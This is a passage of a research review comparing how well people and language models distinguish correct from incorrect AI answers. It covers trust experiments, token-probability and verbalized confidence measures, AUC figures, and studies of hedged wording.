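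People in Study 3 also rated their confidence in each of their answers. Their confidence was about the same whether the chatbot was set to be right or wrong. Still, a rating ten points higher went with 22% greater odds that the person's answer was correct.

### Trust without discrimination

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested feedback separately. In their first experiment, 123 students answered questions on physics, probability, logic and facts, then discussed five of them with a model that had been told which answer to defend. In the first four discussions, the model defended the right answer every time, half the time or never. The researchers used the fifth to measure how much the students relied on the model by then.

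Across the experiments, people who learned the correct answer after each discussion relied on a consistently right model 67% of the time and on a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%. These figures measure how well people distinguish good advisers from bad ones. They don't measure how well people distinguish right answers from wrong ones, because even a model that had always been right might defend a false answer in the last discussion. Jones and colleagues found little sign of this second ability, which is closer to the discrimination gap. Arguments for true answers were more persuasive than arguments for false ones only when participants had been very confident in their own answer beforehand.

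Some experiments can't measure discrimination. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked 3,132 people across five experiments about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose questions that their model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong, which let them study deference to AI when deferring was a mistake.

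In one experiment, people without AI declined to answer 44% of the time, compared with 3% for people who could ask for AI advice. In another, average confidence rose from 29.6 to 75.9 on a 100-point scale when advice was available, while the share of correct answers fell from 28% to 10%.

If all six pieces of advice are wrong, the AUC is undefined. If one is right, each participant provides five pairs, all containing the same right answer, and the AUC of a participant who guesses has a standard error of about 0.34. Recruiting thousands more people wouldn't solve this, because they would all judge the same right answer. If that answer concerned a famous film, the AUC would mostly reflect how many people had seen it. Marcoccia and colleagues show that people trusted bad advice, but the same people might have trusted good advice more.

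### Reasoning traces and explanations

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* comes closer to the original experiment, because its participants judged directly whether each answer was right. The 125 participants were high-school graduates recruited through Prolific. They knew some science and mathematics but were unlikely to solve the problems themselves. The problems came from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering institutes, and the answers came from DeepSeek R1, a model that writes out long reasoning before it answers. Each person judged four right answers and four wrong ones. Half the problems were the same for everyone, and the rest were drawn at random. Participants earned $3 plus 25 cents for each correct judgement.

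The researchers divided the participants into five groups of 25. One group saw only the solution. The other groups each also saw either R1's full reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, an explanation that argued for the answer, or an explanation that argued both for and against it. Another model wrote both kinds of explanation after R1 had answered.

| Shown with the solution | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | One-point area | False trust (share of accepted answers that were wrong) |
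|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.531 | 47.3% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.580 | 43.9% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.575 | 43.6% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.605 | 41.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.604 | 40.9% |

People who saw the full trace and people who saw arguments for and against both judged 60.4% of the answers correctly, so the paper's figures don't support its conclusion that only the arguments genuinely improved discrimination. People who saw the trace accepted many more right answers than people who saw only the solution, and no more wrong ones. Those who saw the summary accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than the solution-only group. False trust was highest when people saw the solution alone, although the paper describes traces and one-sided explanations as increasing it.

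The two-sided explanation did have the lowest rate of wrong answers accepted, which matters if believing a false answer is worse than doubting a true one. However, each group made only about 200 judgements, so the standard error is about 0.035 for each area and about 0.05 for the difference between two groups. Even the largest difference in the table, 0.074, could easily be due to chance.

An earlier experiment also gives little reason to think that two-sided arguments improve discrimination. In *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), 192 people answered two-option questions on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They could question GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked, and they knew it was right most of the time. Its initial answer was right on three of each person's four questions. Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for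 both options. They moved less towards the model's answer overall than the other half did, and they did better on the questions it got wrong. But the difference between how far they moved towards right answers and how far they moved towards wrong ones was not significantly larger than in the other half.

Across both groups, people reached the right answer 71% of the time, but would have been right 75% of the time if they had always accepted the model's initial answer. They reached the right answer on 72 of the 192 questions that the model initially got wrong. These figures imply that they accepted about 82% of its right answers and 62% of its wrong ones, for a one-point area of 0.60. This may overstate how well people discriminated, because in 20 of those 72 cases the model switched to the right answer during the conversation. In 40 others, people caught the model contradicting itself or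 worked out the answer by probing it in different ways.

The areas in these two experiments range from 0.53 to 0.60. Under the bell-curve assumption, the five groups in the false-trust study would have full AUCs between 0.54 and 0.66, which is broadly in line with the original result. The participants had a financial reason to judge carefully, so carelessness alone is less likely to explain the weak human scores.

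Knowing the answer seems to have helped more. Before each problem, participants in the false-trust study said whether they knew the answer immediately, might solve it with time, or couldn't solve it. Among people who saw only the solution, those who claimed to know the answer judged it correctly 80% of the time, compared with 47% for those who couldn't solve the problem. These figures are rough because the researchers deliberately recruited people who would know few of the answers. Steyvers and colleagues found no benefit from self-rated knowledge, but they asked about whole topics instead of individual questions.

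### When people can check

The clearest evidence against near-chance discrimination comes from *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026). In this experiment, 192 people without medical jobs saw eight difficult two-option medical questions, each with an answer from GPT-4o mini. Four of the model's answers were right. Participants could open the links in the answer or use a Google search panel. They then gave their own answer and rated their confidence in the model's answer from 1 to 5.

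A quarter of the participants saw the answers with no information about the model's uncertainty. They agreed with 82% of the right answers and 47% of the wrong ones, which gives a one-point area of 0.67. Their average confidence in the model's answer was 4.20 when it was right and 2.80 when it was wrong. The published confidence intervals imply standard deviations of about 1.0 and 1.4 points for individual ratings. If the ratings were roughly bell-shaped, the AUC of the ratings was about 0.79, as high as the models' own scores in the original study. The difference between 0.67 and 0.79 illustrates how much information can be lost by recording only whether people accept or reject an answer.

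This AUC is estimated from only eight answers. If everyone had reacted to each answer the same way, the standard error for guessing would be about 0.22, however many people took part. One or two obviously bad answers could have produced much of the difference. For instance, some participants noticed broken links and took them as a sign that the model had made a mistake.

Searching may also have helped people in this group, who opened links on about 56% of questions and searched on about 34%. But every group could search, so the experiment doesn't show how well people would have done without it. One participant said they
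had checked the answers carefully and felt very confident, but they got only half of the questions right.

The other three groups saw the model's uncertainty as a single score for the answer, as scores for each step of the reasoning, or as shading on individual words. None of these displays significantly improved accuracy. Scores for each step made people less likely to check for themselves, and they opened links on only 32% of questions. In all three groups, people were again more confident in the model's answer when it was right, by 0.6 to 1.0 points.

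In a second study by Recchia and colleagues, participants researched GPT-4's long answers online and became more confident in them, including the wrong ones. This could happen if people search for a statement in the answer, find that it is true, and don't notice that the conclusion doesn't follow from it.

How well people judge answers also depends on the type of help they get. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) had people check AI-generated answers against a source document, using either the whole document, a tool that found relevant passages, or a language model's explanation of whether the document supported the answer. The passage tool saved time without reducing quality. The explanations also saved time, but people relied on them too much and became less accurate, and there was evidence that long answers made this worse.

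Explanations had the opposite effect in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), which used questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. People who saw a model's explanations agreed with 89.2% of its right answers and corrected 47.5% of its wrong ones, both the highest rates among the four kinds of support tested. The one-point area is at least 0.68, and it would be higher if some people rejected a wrong answer but then chose another wrong one. Explanations may have been more useful here than in the exam problems from India because LSAT questions test reasoning and supply the facts needed, so readers can check an argument against the passage.

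### Programmers and doctors

Programmers reviewing code also have the information they need to judge it. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) showed short functions to 86 Python programmers, two thirds of them professional developers. Each function came with an assertion that GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 had written. An assertion is a line of code that raises an error if a stated condition is false. Each programmer judged ten assertions, half of them correct.

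The programmers recognised 73.9% of the correct assertions but only 49.0% of the incorrect ones, which gives an area under the ROC curve of 0.61 when calculated from that single point. For example, one function returned the elements common to two lists, without duplicates. The incorrect assertion for it failed whenever the first list contained a shared element twice. Only 10% of the programmers who saw this assertion noticed the mistake, while 92% of those who saw the correct version accepted it.

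Grading these judgements by confidence would probably add little discrimination. Confidence was about 4 out of 5 whether the assertion was right or wrong, and whether or not the programmer had judged it correctly. The full AUC may therefore be close to 0.61, rather than the 0.67 that the bell-curve assumption would give.

Neither programming experience nor skill in Python predicted accuracy. Comments explaining the assertions didn't help overall, and comments that left out part of what the assertion required made people more confident than no comment did. Programmers who correctly rejected a wrong assertion took 123 seconds on average, while those who accepted one took 97. The extra time may have helped them find the problem, or they may have spent it confirming a problem they had already spotted.

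Outside an experiment, programmers can run the code. In *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026), 52.8% of scientists' accounts of using an assistant mentioned running the code. These self-reports don't measure how many errors the scientists catch. The scientists' confidence in their checks had no reliable connection with the checks they reported, and was more closely related to their confidence in the tool and in themselves.

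Evidence from medicine suggests that expertise only partly protects people from bad advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms after seeing suggested ratings they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

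| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong | One-point area, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 0.50 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 0.53 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 0.64 |

The areas are minimums because a radiologist could reject a wrong suggestion but still choose another wrong rating. The suggestions were simulated and came without a language model's fluent explanations, so the experiment shows how expertise affects the use of automated advice in general. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, similarly reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong AI outputs more often.

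Experts can find mistakes in chatbots' answers within their own fields. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), all ten specialists pointed out incorrect content before the researchers gave them a list of errors to look for, and half worried about plausible statements that would mislead non-experts. These results don't show how well the specialists discriminate, because someone who doubted every answer would find every error. Calculating an AUC would require counting how often the specialists doubted correct answers.

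People can also become experts on a model instead of a subject. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) taught users to recognise the kinds of question a model often gets wrong. This helped them predict whether the model would succeed on a particular question, although earlier measures of joint human and AI accuracy had shown no benefit on that task. Such users could, to some extent, tell correct answers from incorrect ones before reading them.

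## How well a model's own confidence discriminates

People's AUC in these experiments ranged from near chance to about 0.8, depending on what they knew and what they could check. Models' AUC varies at least as much, from about 0.5 to 0.96, so the size of the discrimination gap depends heavily on which models, questions and methods a researcher picks. Steyvers and colleagues got their 0.75 to 0.78 from three models that answered short questions without writing out reasoning first, and whose token probabilities they could read.

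### Why token probabilities carry information

Token probabilities are computed from raw scores called logits. If the logit for "velocity" is far above the logit for "linear momentum", a small change in the question probably wouldn't change the answer. If the two logits are close, an irrelevant detail could determine which answer the model gives, so answers with close logits should be wrong more often.

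Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, tested this idea with images in which they controlled the strength of the evidence. In one task, Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model from Alibaba, had to identify the higher-contrast of two patches. Many images had the same difference in contrast but varied in irrelevant ways, such as visual noise and the position of the patches. Among equally difficult images, the model was right more often when its two answer logits were further apart. Across all images, the distance between the logits predicted correctness with an AUC of 0.907, compared with 0.864 for the true difficulty of the image.

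The errors also followed the pattern expected of an ideal observer. As the images became easier, the logits moved further apart on right answers and closer together on wrong ones. The pattern held in three visual tasks and one memory task. In more complex visual reasoning, the logits still predicted correctness, but the pattern disappeared. The explanation is therefore well supported for simple choices between two options, but it is only a plausible analogy for exam questions and trivia.

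### Confident errors and divided probabilities

Token probabilities measure how strongly the model's evidence favours an answer, so misleading evidence produces a confident error. *Mind the Confidence Gap* (Chhikara, 2025) gives the example of a model that was asked who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 and answered "Geoffrey Hinton" with 93% confidence. The correct answer is Michio Sugeno. Hinton's name may have scored so highly because he is one of the best-known researchers in neural networks.

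Asking again doesn't expose an error like this if the model keeps giving the same wrong name. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) describes an experiment in which Tan and colleagues drew fifteen answers to each question and scored them by semantic entropy, which groups answers by meaning and measures how widely they spread across the groups. Its AUC was 0.88 for errors that varied from sample to sample, but 0.46 for errors that all fifteen samples repeated.

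The opposite problem arises when a model is sure of a fact but could word it in several ways. Suppose a model has no doubt that Barack Obama was born in 1961, and would write "1961" with a probability of 0.5, "August 4, 1961" with 0.3 and "in 1961" with 0.2. Each of these scores lower than a wrong answer to some other question that has only one natural wording and a probability of 0.6. Yona and colleagues avoid this by counting contradictions instead of comparing wordings. If A₁ to Aₖ are repeated answers to the same question, the confidence in answer A is

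conf(A) = 1 − (1/k) × Σᵢ [A contradicts Aᵢ]

The bracket is 1 for a contradiction and 0 otherwise. None of the three wordings contradicts another, so the model's confidence in 1961 is 1.

A related problem is that the probability of a whole answer shrinks with every added word, because it is the product of the token probabilities. Cacioli therefore used the average log-probability per token, but an average can still include words that have little to do with the answer. In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, the average over the answer alone had an AUC of 0.80, while the average over the whole reply, including its formatting and a longer explanation, had 0.64.

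### Answers settled by earlier reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they give a final answer, and the reasoning usually already contains that answer. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of reasoning that concludes "therefore the answer should be: C". The final answer token mostly repeats that decision, which pushes its probability towards 1 whether or not C is right.

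Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tried to get around this on two sets of questions by cutting off the reasoning at 95% of its length and reading the option probabilities at that point. The result was still poor for Qwen 3 235B, a large open model that can run with or without reasoning. With reasoning, its token probabilities had AUCs of 0.56 on short factual questions and 0.54 on science and engineering exam questions, compared with 0.73 and 0.71 without reasoning. The comparison is rough because the samples of factual questions differed in size and reasoning changes which answers are wrong.

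Choosing when to read the probabilities is difficult. On a harder set of exam questions, Google's Gemini 3 Flash had often not settled on an option 95% of the way through its reasoning, and the AUC at that point was about 0.52. The AUC rose only to 0.58 after the reasoning was complete.

Reasoning also makes errors more alike. Althoubi ran two smaller Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off, using the same weights each time, and collected eight answers to each problem. The "collision index" is the chance that two wrong answers to a problem, drawn at random, are the same:

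C = Σₐ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

Here n is the number of wrong answers and nₐ is the number of those that give answer a. If four of five wrong answers are the same, C is 12/20, or 0.6. Turning reasoning on raised the average index in all ten comparisons. For the 8-billion-parameter model, it rose from 0.38 to 0.51 on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems.

This should make agreement among answers a worse guide to correctness, and for the 8-billion-parameter model the AUC of agreement did fall, from 0.95 to 0.92 on MATH-500 and from 0.87 to 0.81 on four other benchmarks. The larger model showed similar drops. But the version without reasoning had the higher AUC on only three of the five datasets, so the effect is modest. Reasoning seems to weaken agreement as a guide to correctness much less than it weakens the probability of the final token.

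Althoubi also reports that, in the smaller model, a higher log-probability for the answer predicted correct answers with reasoning off and errors with it on. This finding rests on log-probability's weight in a formula that combined six signals, which was +0.129 without reasoning and −0.176 with it. In the larger model, the weight was negative in both modes. These weights show what log-probability adds to the other five signals, so a negative weight doesn't establish that log-probability alone would have an AUC below 0.5.

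### The range of reported AUCs

Yona and colleagues reviewed published AUCs for factual questions and found that they cluster between 0.70 and 0.85, citing three studies. Farquhar and colleagues got an average of 0.79 with semantic entropy over 30 combinations of model and task. Savage and colleagues found that GPT-4 reached at most 0.79 on medical questions. Kang and colleagues got 0.68 to 0.72 for GPT-4o-mini when it wrote biographies, which involve many obscure facts. The last result falls partly below the range, which is best read as a summary of typical values. The original three models had AUCs within the range, from 0.73 to 0.85 on their full question sets.

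Results from 2026 are more spread out:

| Models | Questions | Method | AUC | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters | Trivia | Average token log-probability | 0.76–0.85 | Cacioli |
| Gemma 3, Gemma 4, GPT-4o and Qwen 3, no reasoning | Short factual questions, four options | Token probability | 0.62–0.74 | Kumaran |
| The same four | Exam questions, ten options | Token probability | 0.67–0.80 | Kumaran |
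| Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen 3, with reasoning | Factual and exam questions, some very hard | Token probability | 0.54–0.74 | Kumaran |
| Qwen3 8B and 32B | Competition mathematics (MATH-500) | Agreement among eight answers | 0.92–0.96 | Althoubi |
| The same two | Four other mathematics and exam benchmarks | Agreement among eight answers | 0.81–0.89 | Althoubi |

The token probabilities of these newer models don't discriminate better than GPT-3.5's did in 2023. That fits Yona and colleagues' argument that models have become more accurate mainly by learning more facts, and much less by getting better at separating what they know from what they don't. But the questions have become harder, so the comparison isn't a clean test of progress.

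Agreement does best on competition mathematics, probably because a wrong answer there can be almost any number or expression. Errors scatter, while right answers coincide. On multiple-choice questions, lucky guesses limit the AUC, and Althoubi works out the highest value they allow. Suppose a model has accuracy a, knows a share K of the answers, and guesses the rest with a chance g of being right. Then

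K = (a − g) / (1 − g)

Highest AUC = K/a + ½ × (1 − K) × g/a

The first term covers right answers that the model knew, which can rank above every wrong one. The second covers lucky guesses, which tie with the wrong answers and earn half credit. Gemma 3 12B got 38.6% of a set of four-option science questions right, so more than half of its right answers would have been guesses. The highest possible AUC was therefore 0.735, which makes the model's agreement AUC of 0.605 less poor than it looks.

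For the questions that Steyvers and colleagues selected, the same formula gives a maximum AUC of about 0.86 for GPT-3.5 and 0.83 for PaLM2. The models' actual AUCs of about 0.75 are therefore closer to that maximum than they look.

A model's confidence can also discriminate better on some kinds of question than on others. Cacioli found that token log-probabilities carried less information about correctness on Natural Questions, a second factual dataset, than on trivia for all four models, and that science and technology was the weakest area of trivia for each. The values are lower still for picking out the right responses to a single question. Zhou and colleagues report within-question AUCs of 0.53 to 0.67 across five models for one token-level score, the logit gap. The same models got 0.67 to 0.78 on a related measure of how well the score ranked different questions.

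### Confidence methods compared on the same answers

AUCs from different studies reflect differences in the model and the questions as well as the method. The gated-automation study, from November 2026, avoids this by applying several methods to one set of answers. Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, answered about 10,700 test questions. Nearly all of them came from SQuAD, a reading test in which a passage contains the answer.

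The most accurate method was a confidence head, a small classifier that takes the model's hidden state as input. The hidden state is the set of internal numbers from which the model computes the next token. The head multiplies 2,304 of these numbers by learned weights and converts the sum into a probability that the answer is correct. The researchers trained the head on about 75,000 automatically graded answers, without changing the model. They also trained classifiers that were given only the passage, the question and the answer. The judge was the same Gemma model, prompted in a separate call to score the answer.

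| Method | AUC on test questions from the training datasets | Average AUC on six new datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence head | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Trained text classifiers | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Average token log-probability | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Model used as judge | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Verbalized confidence | 0.57 | 0.60 |

The head beat the judge by 0.16 on familiar data and 0.13 on new datasets, but it was trained on graded answers, while the judge had only a prompt. The judge was also a very small model, and a larger one might do better. On TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions and supplies no passage, the judge scored 0.66 and the head 0.62, but the 164 test questions are too few to show which is better. The head's clear lead therefore comes from the reading comprehension questions.

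The text classifiers told correct answers from incorrect ones as well as the model's token log-probabilities did, without access to the model's probabilities or hidden state. The text of a question and answer can therefore contain usable clues about correctness, at least when a passage comes with it, and human readers might be able to use those clues too. However, the classifiers learned from tens of thousands of graded examples, and no participant in the reading experiments had that much training.

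Kumaran compared token probabilities with verbalized confidence in larger models that answered without reasoning. The models stated their confidence by choosing one of ten labels from "no chance" to "almost certain":

| Model | Factual questions: token probability | Factual questions: verbalized | Exam questions: token probability | Exam questions: verbalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
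| Gemma 4 31B | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

Token probabilities did better in every case, averaging 0.71 compared with 0.59 for the labels. When the models gave a number from 0 to 100 instead, the average was 0.57. Gemma 4 wrote 100 in more than 98% of its valid replies to the exam questions, so its ratings barely distinguished one answer from another.

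Token probabilities lose much of this advantage when models reason. Verbalized confidence did better in four of the seven comparisons that Kumaran could make with reasoning models. On the exam questions, verbalized confidence scored 0.70 for Qwen 3, against 0.54 for token probabilities. For Gemini 3 Flash, token probabilities did better, at 0.74 against 0.68.

It is harder to say how well P(True) discriminates. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared it with verbalized confidence on MMLU questions, using six open models. In the usual chat format, P(True) was better calibrated than a stated percentage for all six. But the paper measured calibration, not AUC, so the best evidence on discrimination is still GPT-4o's AUC of 0.85 on the full set of trivia questions in the original study.

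They also showed each model the same answer either as its own earlier reply or as part of the user's message. Confidence was higher when the answer was presented as the model's own, by an average of 16 percentage points with P(True), 18 with a stated percentage and 27 with verbal labels. This bias would lower the AUC if it raised confidence more for wrong answers than for right ones.

Some useful signals need no access to the model's internals. In Althoubi's experiments, shorter replies were more likely to be right, because models write more on hard problems. On MATH-500, length alone had an AUC of 0.84 to 0.93 across eight model configurations, but on multiple-choice questions it ranged from 0.52 to 0.80. Counting words such as "maybe" and "wait" gave an AUC of 0.81 for one model on MATH-500. This fell to 0.47 after adjusting for length, so the count had mostly reflected reply length. On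 new benchmarks, combining six signals, including agreement and length, worked no better than agreement alone.

### What verbalized confidence tracks

Kumaran's main finding, published in June 2026, helps explain why verbalized confidence discriminates so poorly. Each model answered a question and then, in a separate prompt, rated its confidence. In a third prompt, the model saw its answer again and chose whether to give it to the user or abstain. The model rated its confidence before any prompt mentioned this choice. For each confidence score, Kumaran computed one AUC for separating right answers from wrong ones and another for separating answers the model chose to give from those it withheld.

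In the models without reasoning, verbal labels predicted commitment better than correctness by a median of 0.13, while the median difference for token probabilities was only 0.02. In the four reasoning models, verbal labels also predicted commitment better than correctness in 15 of 16 combinations of model and dataset.

This difference alone doesn't prove that verbalized confidence measures something other than correctness. If a model withholds every answer it rates below some level, its ratings will predict that choice almost perfectly, however weakly they predict correctness. Kumaran therefore removed the part of the verbal ratings that token probabilities could account for. If the ratings were just a noisy estimate of correctness, the remainder should have predicted neither commitment nor correctness. It predicted commitment (median AUC 0.64) but not correctness (median 0.49). The test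 assumes that token probabilities capture most of the model's information about correctness, which is reasonable for the models without reasoning but doubtful for the others.

Kumaran also trained classifiers on Gemma 4's hidden state immediately after it had answered a factual question. The classifiers had an AUC of 0.94 for predicting whether the model would later commit or abstain, but only 0.66 for predicting whether its answer was correct, the same as the model's token probabilities on those questions. The confidence head did much better, at 0.88, but it had far more graded answers to learn from, and its questions came with passages, whereas Gemma 4 had to answer from memory. How much a model's hidden state reveals about its errors may therefore depend on whether the model misread a text or didn't know a fact. Yona and colleagues doubt that any internal signal separates true from false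 answers across the full range of obscure facts, though they acknowledge that better methods of reading hidden states could prove them wrong.

### Which models expose token probabilities

Measuring the discrimination gap as Steyvers and colleagues did requires token probabilities, which OpenAI and Anthropic withhold for their current models and Google provides only in part. Even Kumaran, a researcher at Google DeepMind, could get them for only some models. OpenAI's public service returned them for GPT-4o. Kumaran obtained them for Gemini 3 Flash through an internal Google service, so outside users may not be able to do the same. They were also available for Qwen 3 235B through Google's cloud platform, but not for Kimi K2 Think or GPT-OSS-120B. Both are open models, so access to their probabilities depends on who runs them.

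Researchers measuring the gap for a closed model have to use another score. Agreement among repeated answers requires only the model's text output and performed well in Althoubi's tests, but it multiplies the computation by the number of samples. A trained text classifier also needs no access to the model's internals, but its AUC would reflect the classifier more than the model's own confidence. Verbalized confidence takes the least computation but usually discriminates worst.

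### A moving reference point

The choice of confidence score can change the sign of the gap, even when people's ability to spot errors stays the same. No one has measured how well people judge Gemma 4's answers. If they had the same AUC of 0.59 as the participants who read GPT-3.5's explanations, the gap on the ten-option exam questions would be 0.21 with token probabilities, 0.05 with verbal labels and −0.09 with stated numbers.

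The gap can be small even when people judge answers poorly. With reasoning on, Qwen 3's token probabilities had an AUC of 0.54 on the same kind of exam questions. Readers with an AUC of 0.59 would beat that but still do only slightly better than chance. Even if readers improved to match GPT-3.5's 0.75, they would rank the wrong answer above the right one in a quarter of pairs. Yona and colleagues know of no method that reaches 0.95 on questions that depend heavily on factual knowledge.

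People can score higher than the model, however. A reader with a reference book can find out in a minute that the 2010 award went to Sugeno.

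## Whether a model can pass its confidence on to people

Many readers won't take the time to look an answer up. If a model's token probabilities already separate right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of about 0.75, telling readers how high the probability is might help them. Steyvers and colleagues tested this in two further experiments, using explanations worded as unsure, somewhat sure or sure.

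### Three degrees of sureness, three lengths

For Experiment 2, the researchers had the models write new explanations for the same pools of questions. Three different prompts told the model to explain why it was not sure, somewhat sure, or sure of its answer. Each kind of explanation came in three lengths. Long explanations had no word limit. For short explanations, the prompt asked for as few words as possible, which reduced the median length to 24 to 34 words, depending on the model. The shortest version gave no reasons, only a statement such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]."

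Each explanation had nine versions. Each of the 179 participants rated 40 answers and saw only one version of each. The researchers spread the versions evenly over the questions, so the wording was unrelated to the model's confidence. An answer with a probability of 0.95 was as likely to come with "I am not sure" as one with a probability of 0.35.

The models expressed doubt when asked to, even when there was little reason for it. In its long, unsure explanation of the carts question, GPT-3.5 wrote that the carts might have the same speed but different directions, which is impossible for carts that are stuck together. It then concluded that they would have the same velocity.

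For all three models, participants gave higher confidence ratings when the wording was "somewhat sure" than when it was "not sure", and higher still when it was "sure", with Bayes factors above 100 at each step. They also trusted long explanations more than short ones (a Bayes factor of 25) and short ones more than the bare statement (above 100).

People were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones with long explanations (AUC 0.54) than with the bare statement (AUC 0.57).

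In Experiment 3, the prompt instead included the default explanation and told the model to rewrite it as if the model were not sure, somewhat sure or sure. For the question about the carts, the unsure version began "I am not entirely sure, but I believe the answer is [A] Velocity" and then repeated the original explanation of the physics. Another 81 people rated these explanations, which came only from GPT-3.5 and PaLM2. The experiment did not deliberately vary their length.

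### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

Steyvers and colleagues then asked what would have happened if the wording had followed the model's confidence. They used a rule with two thresholds, θ₁ and θ₂. If p is the model's confidence in an answer, the matching explanation is

- unsure if p ≤ θ₁
- somewhat sure if θ₁ < p ≤ θ₂
- sure if p > θ₂

The researchers kept a rating only if the participant had seen the wording that matched the model's confidence. GPT-3.5's thresholds were 0.65 and 0.75, so an answer with a confidence of 0.70 should come with "somewhat sure". They would keep ratings from people who had seen that wording and drop those from people who had seen "sure" or "not sure". This left roughly a third of the ratings, about 13 per person.

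| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM2 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds in Experiment 2 | 0.65, 0.75 | 0.50, 0.70 | 0.50, 0.60 |
| Human AUC, default explanations | 0.589 | 0.602 | 0.592 |
| Human AUC, matched wording (Experiment 2) | 0.694 | 0.652 | 0.689 |
| Share of the discrimination gap closed | 65% | 35% | 51% |
| Human AUC, matched wording (Experiment 3) | 0.678 | 0.689 | not run |
| Share of the discrimination gap closed | 55% | 60% | |

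Calibration also improved. In Experiment 2, the human ECE fell from 0.264 to 0.150 for GPT-3.5, from 0.291 to 0.225 for PaLM2 and from 0.165 to 0.111 for GPT-4o. Readers of GPT-4o's answers were better calibrated than its own P(True) scores, which had an ECE of 0.141. This is possible because the scores were too low, and readers saw a phrase such as "I am sure" without the number behind it.

With about 13 ratings per person and 60 people, the matched AUC has a standard error of about 0.02, which alone makes each share of the gap closed uncertain by 10 to 15 percentage points. The difference between PaLM2's AUCs in Experiments 2 and 3 is 0.037, only slightly larger than its standard error, so the apparently much weaker result in Experiment 2 could be due to chance.

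### A simulation with tuned thresholds

No participant in these experiments used a model whose wording followed its confidence. The researchers instead estimated the improvement by discarding ratings afterwards. This is reasonable because they had balanced the wording across questions, so the remaining ratings aren't a biased selection of easy questions or good judges. But people who used a model with informative hedges could learn to rely on them more, which would raise the AUC further. They could also get tired of the hedges, since with the tuned thresholds about half of GPT-3.5's answers to the selected questions would begin with some form of "I am not sure".

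A more serious problem is that Steyvers and colleagues chose the thresholds using the same ratings they used to measure the result. For each model and experiment, they searched a grid of threshold pairs for the one with the best combination of AUC and ECE. Some of the apparent gain could therefore come from choosing a pair that happened to suit these participants. Experiment 3 doesn't remove this problem, because they tuned new thresholds for it.

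The paper's sensitivity analysis shows roughly how much the choice of thresholds matters. Averaged over all pairs of thresholds, the AUC for GPT-3.5's readers in Experiment 2 was 0.649, which would close about 37% of the gap instead of 65%. There was at least moderate evidence of an improvement for 52% of the pairs. The average probably understates the benefit, because it includes pairs that would attach the same phrase to nearly every answer and so give readers almost no information. The true benefit for GPT-3.5 is likely between the two figures. The public data would allow a fairer estimate, with the thresholds chosen on half of the questions and the AUC computed on the other half.

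### The ceiling set by three phrases

Even a perfect reader couldn't recover the model's full AUC from this wording, because three phrases can't carry as much information as a finely graded probability. Suppose a model's answers fall into the three levels like this:

| | Not sure | Somewhat sure | Sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| Incorrect answers | 50% | 20% | 30% |

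A reader who relies only on the phrases, and ranks them in the right order, gives the correct answer higher confidence when it is "sure" and the incorrect one is not, or when it is "somewhat sure" and the incorrect one is "not sure". Pairs with the same phrase tie and earn half a point:

AUC = (0.60 × 0.70 + 0.20 × 0.50) + ½ × (0.60 × 0.30 + 0.20 × 0.20 + 0.20 × 0.50) = 0.52 + 0.16 = 0.68

Nearly a third of the pairs are ties, and no amount of care in reading the phrases would break them.

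The same arithmetic gives a rough upper limit on the AUC that participants could reach in the experiments. Replacing a perfectly calibrated score, spread evenly from 0.25 to 1, with three phrases at GPT-3.5's thresholds lowers its AUC from 0.77 to 0.72. GPT-3.5's own score had a slightly lower AUC than the ideal one, so the limit for people who used only its phrases was probably about 0.70. Participants reached 0.694. For a calibrated score spread from 0 to 1, GPT-4o's thresholds lower the AUC from 0.83 to 0.77.

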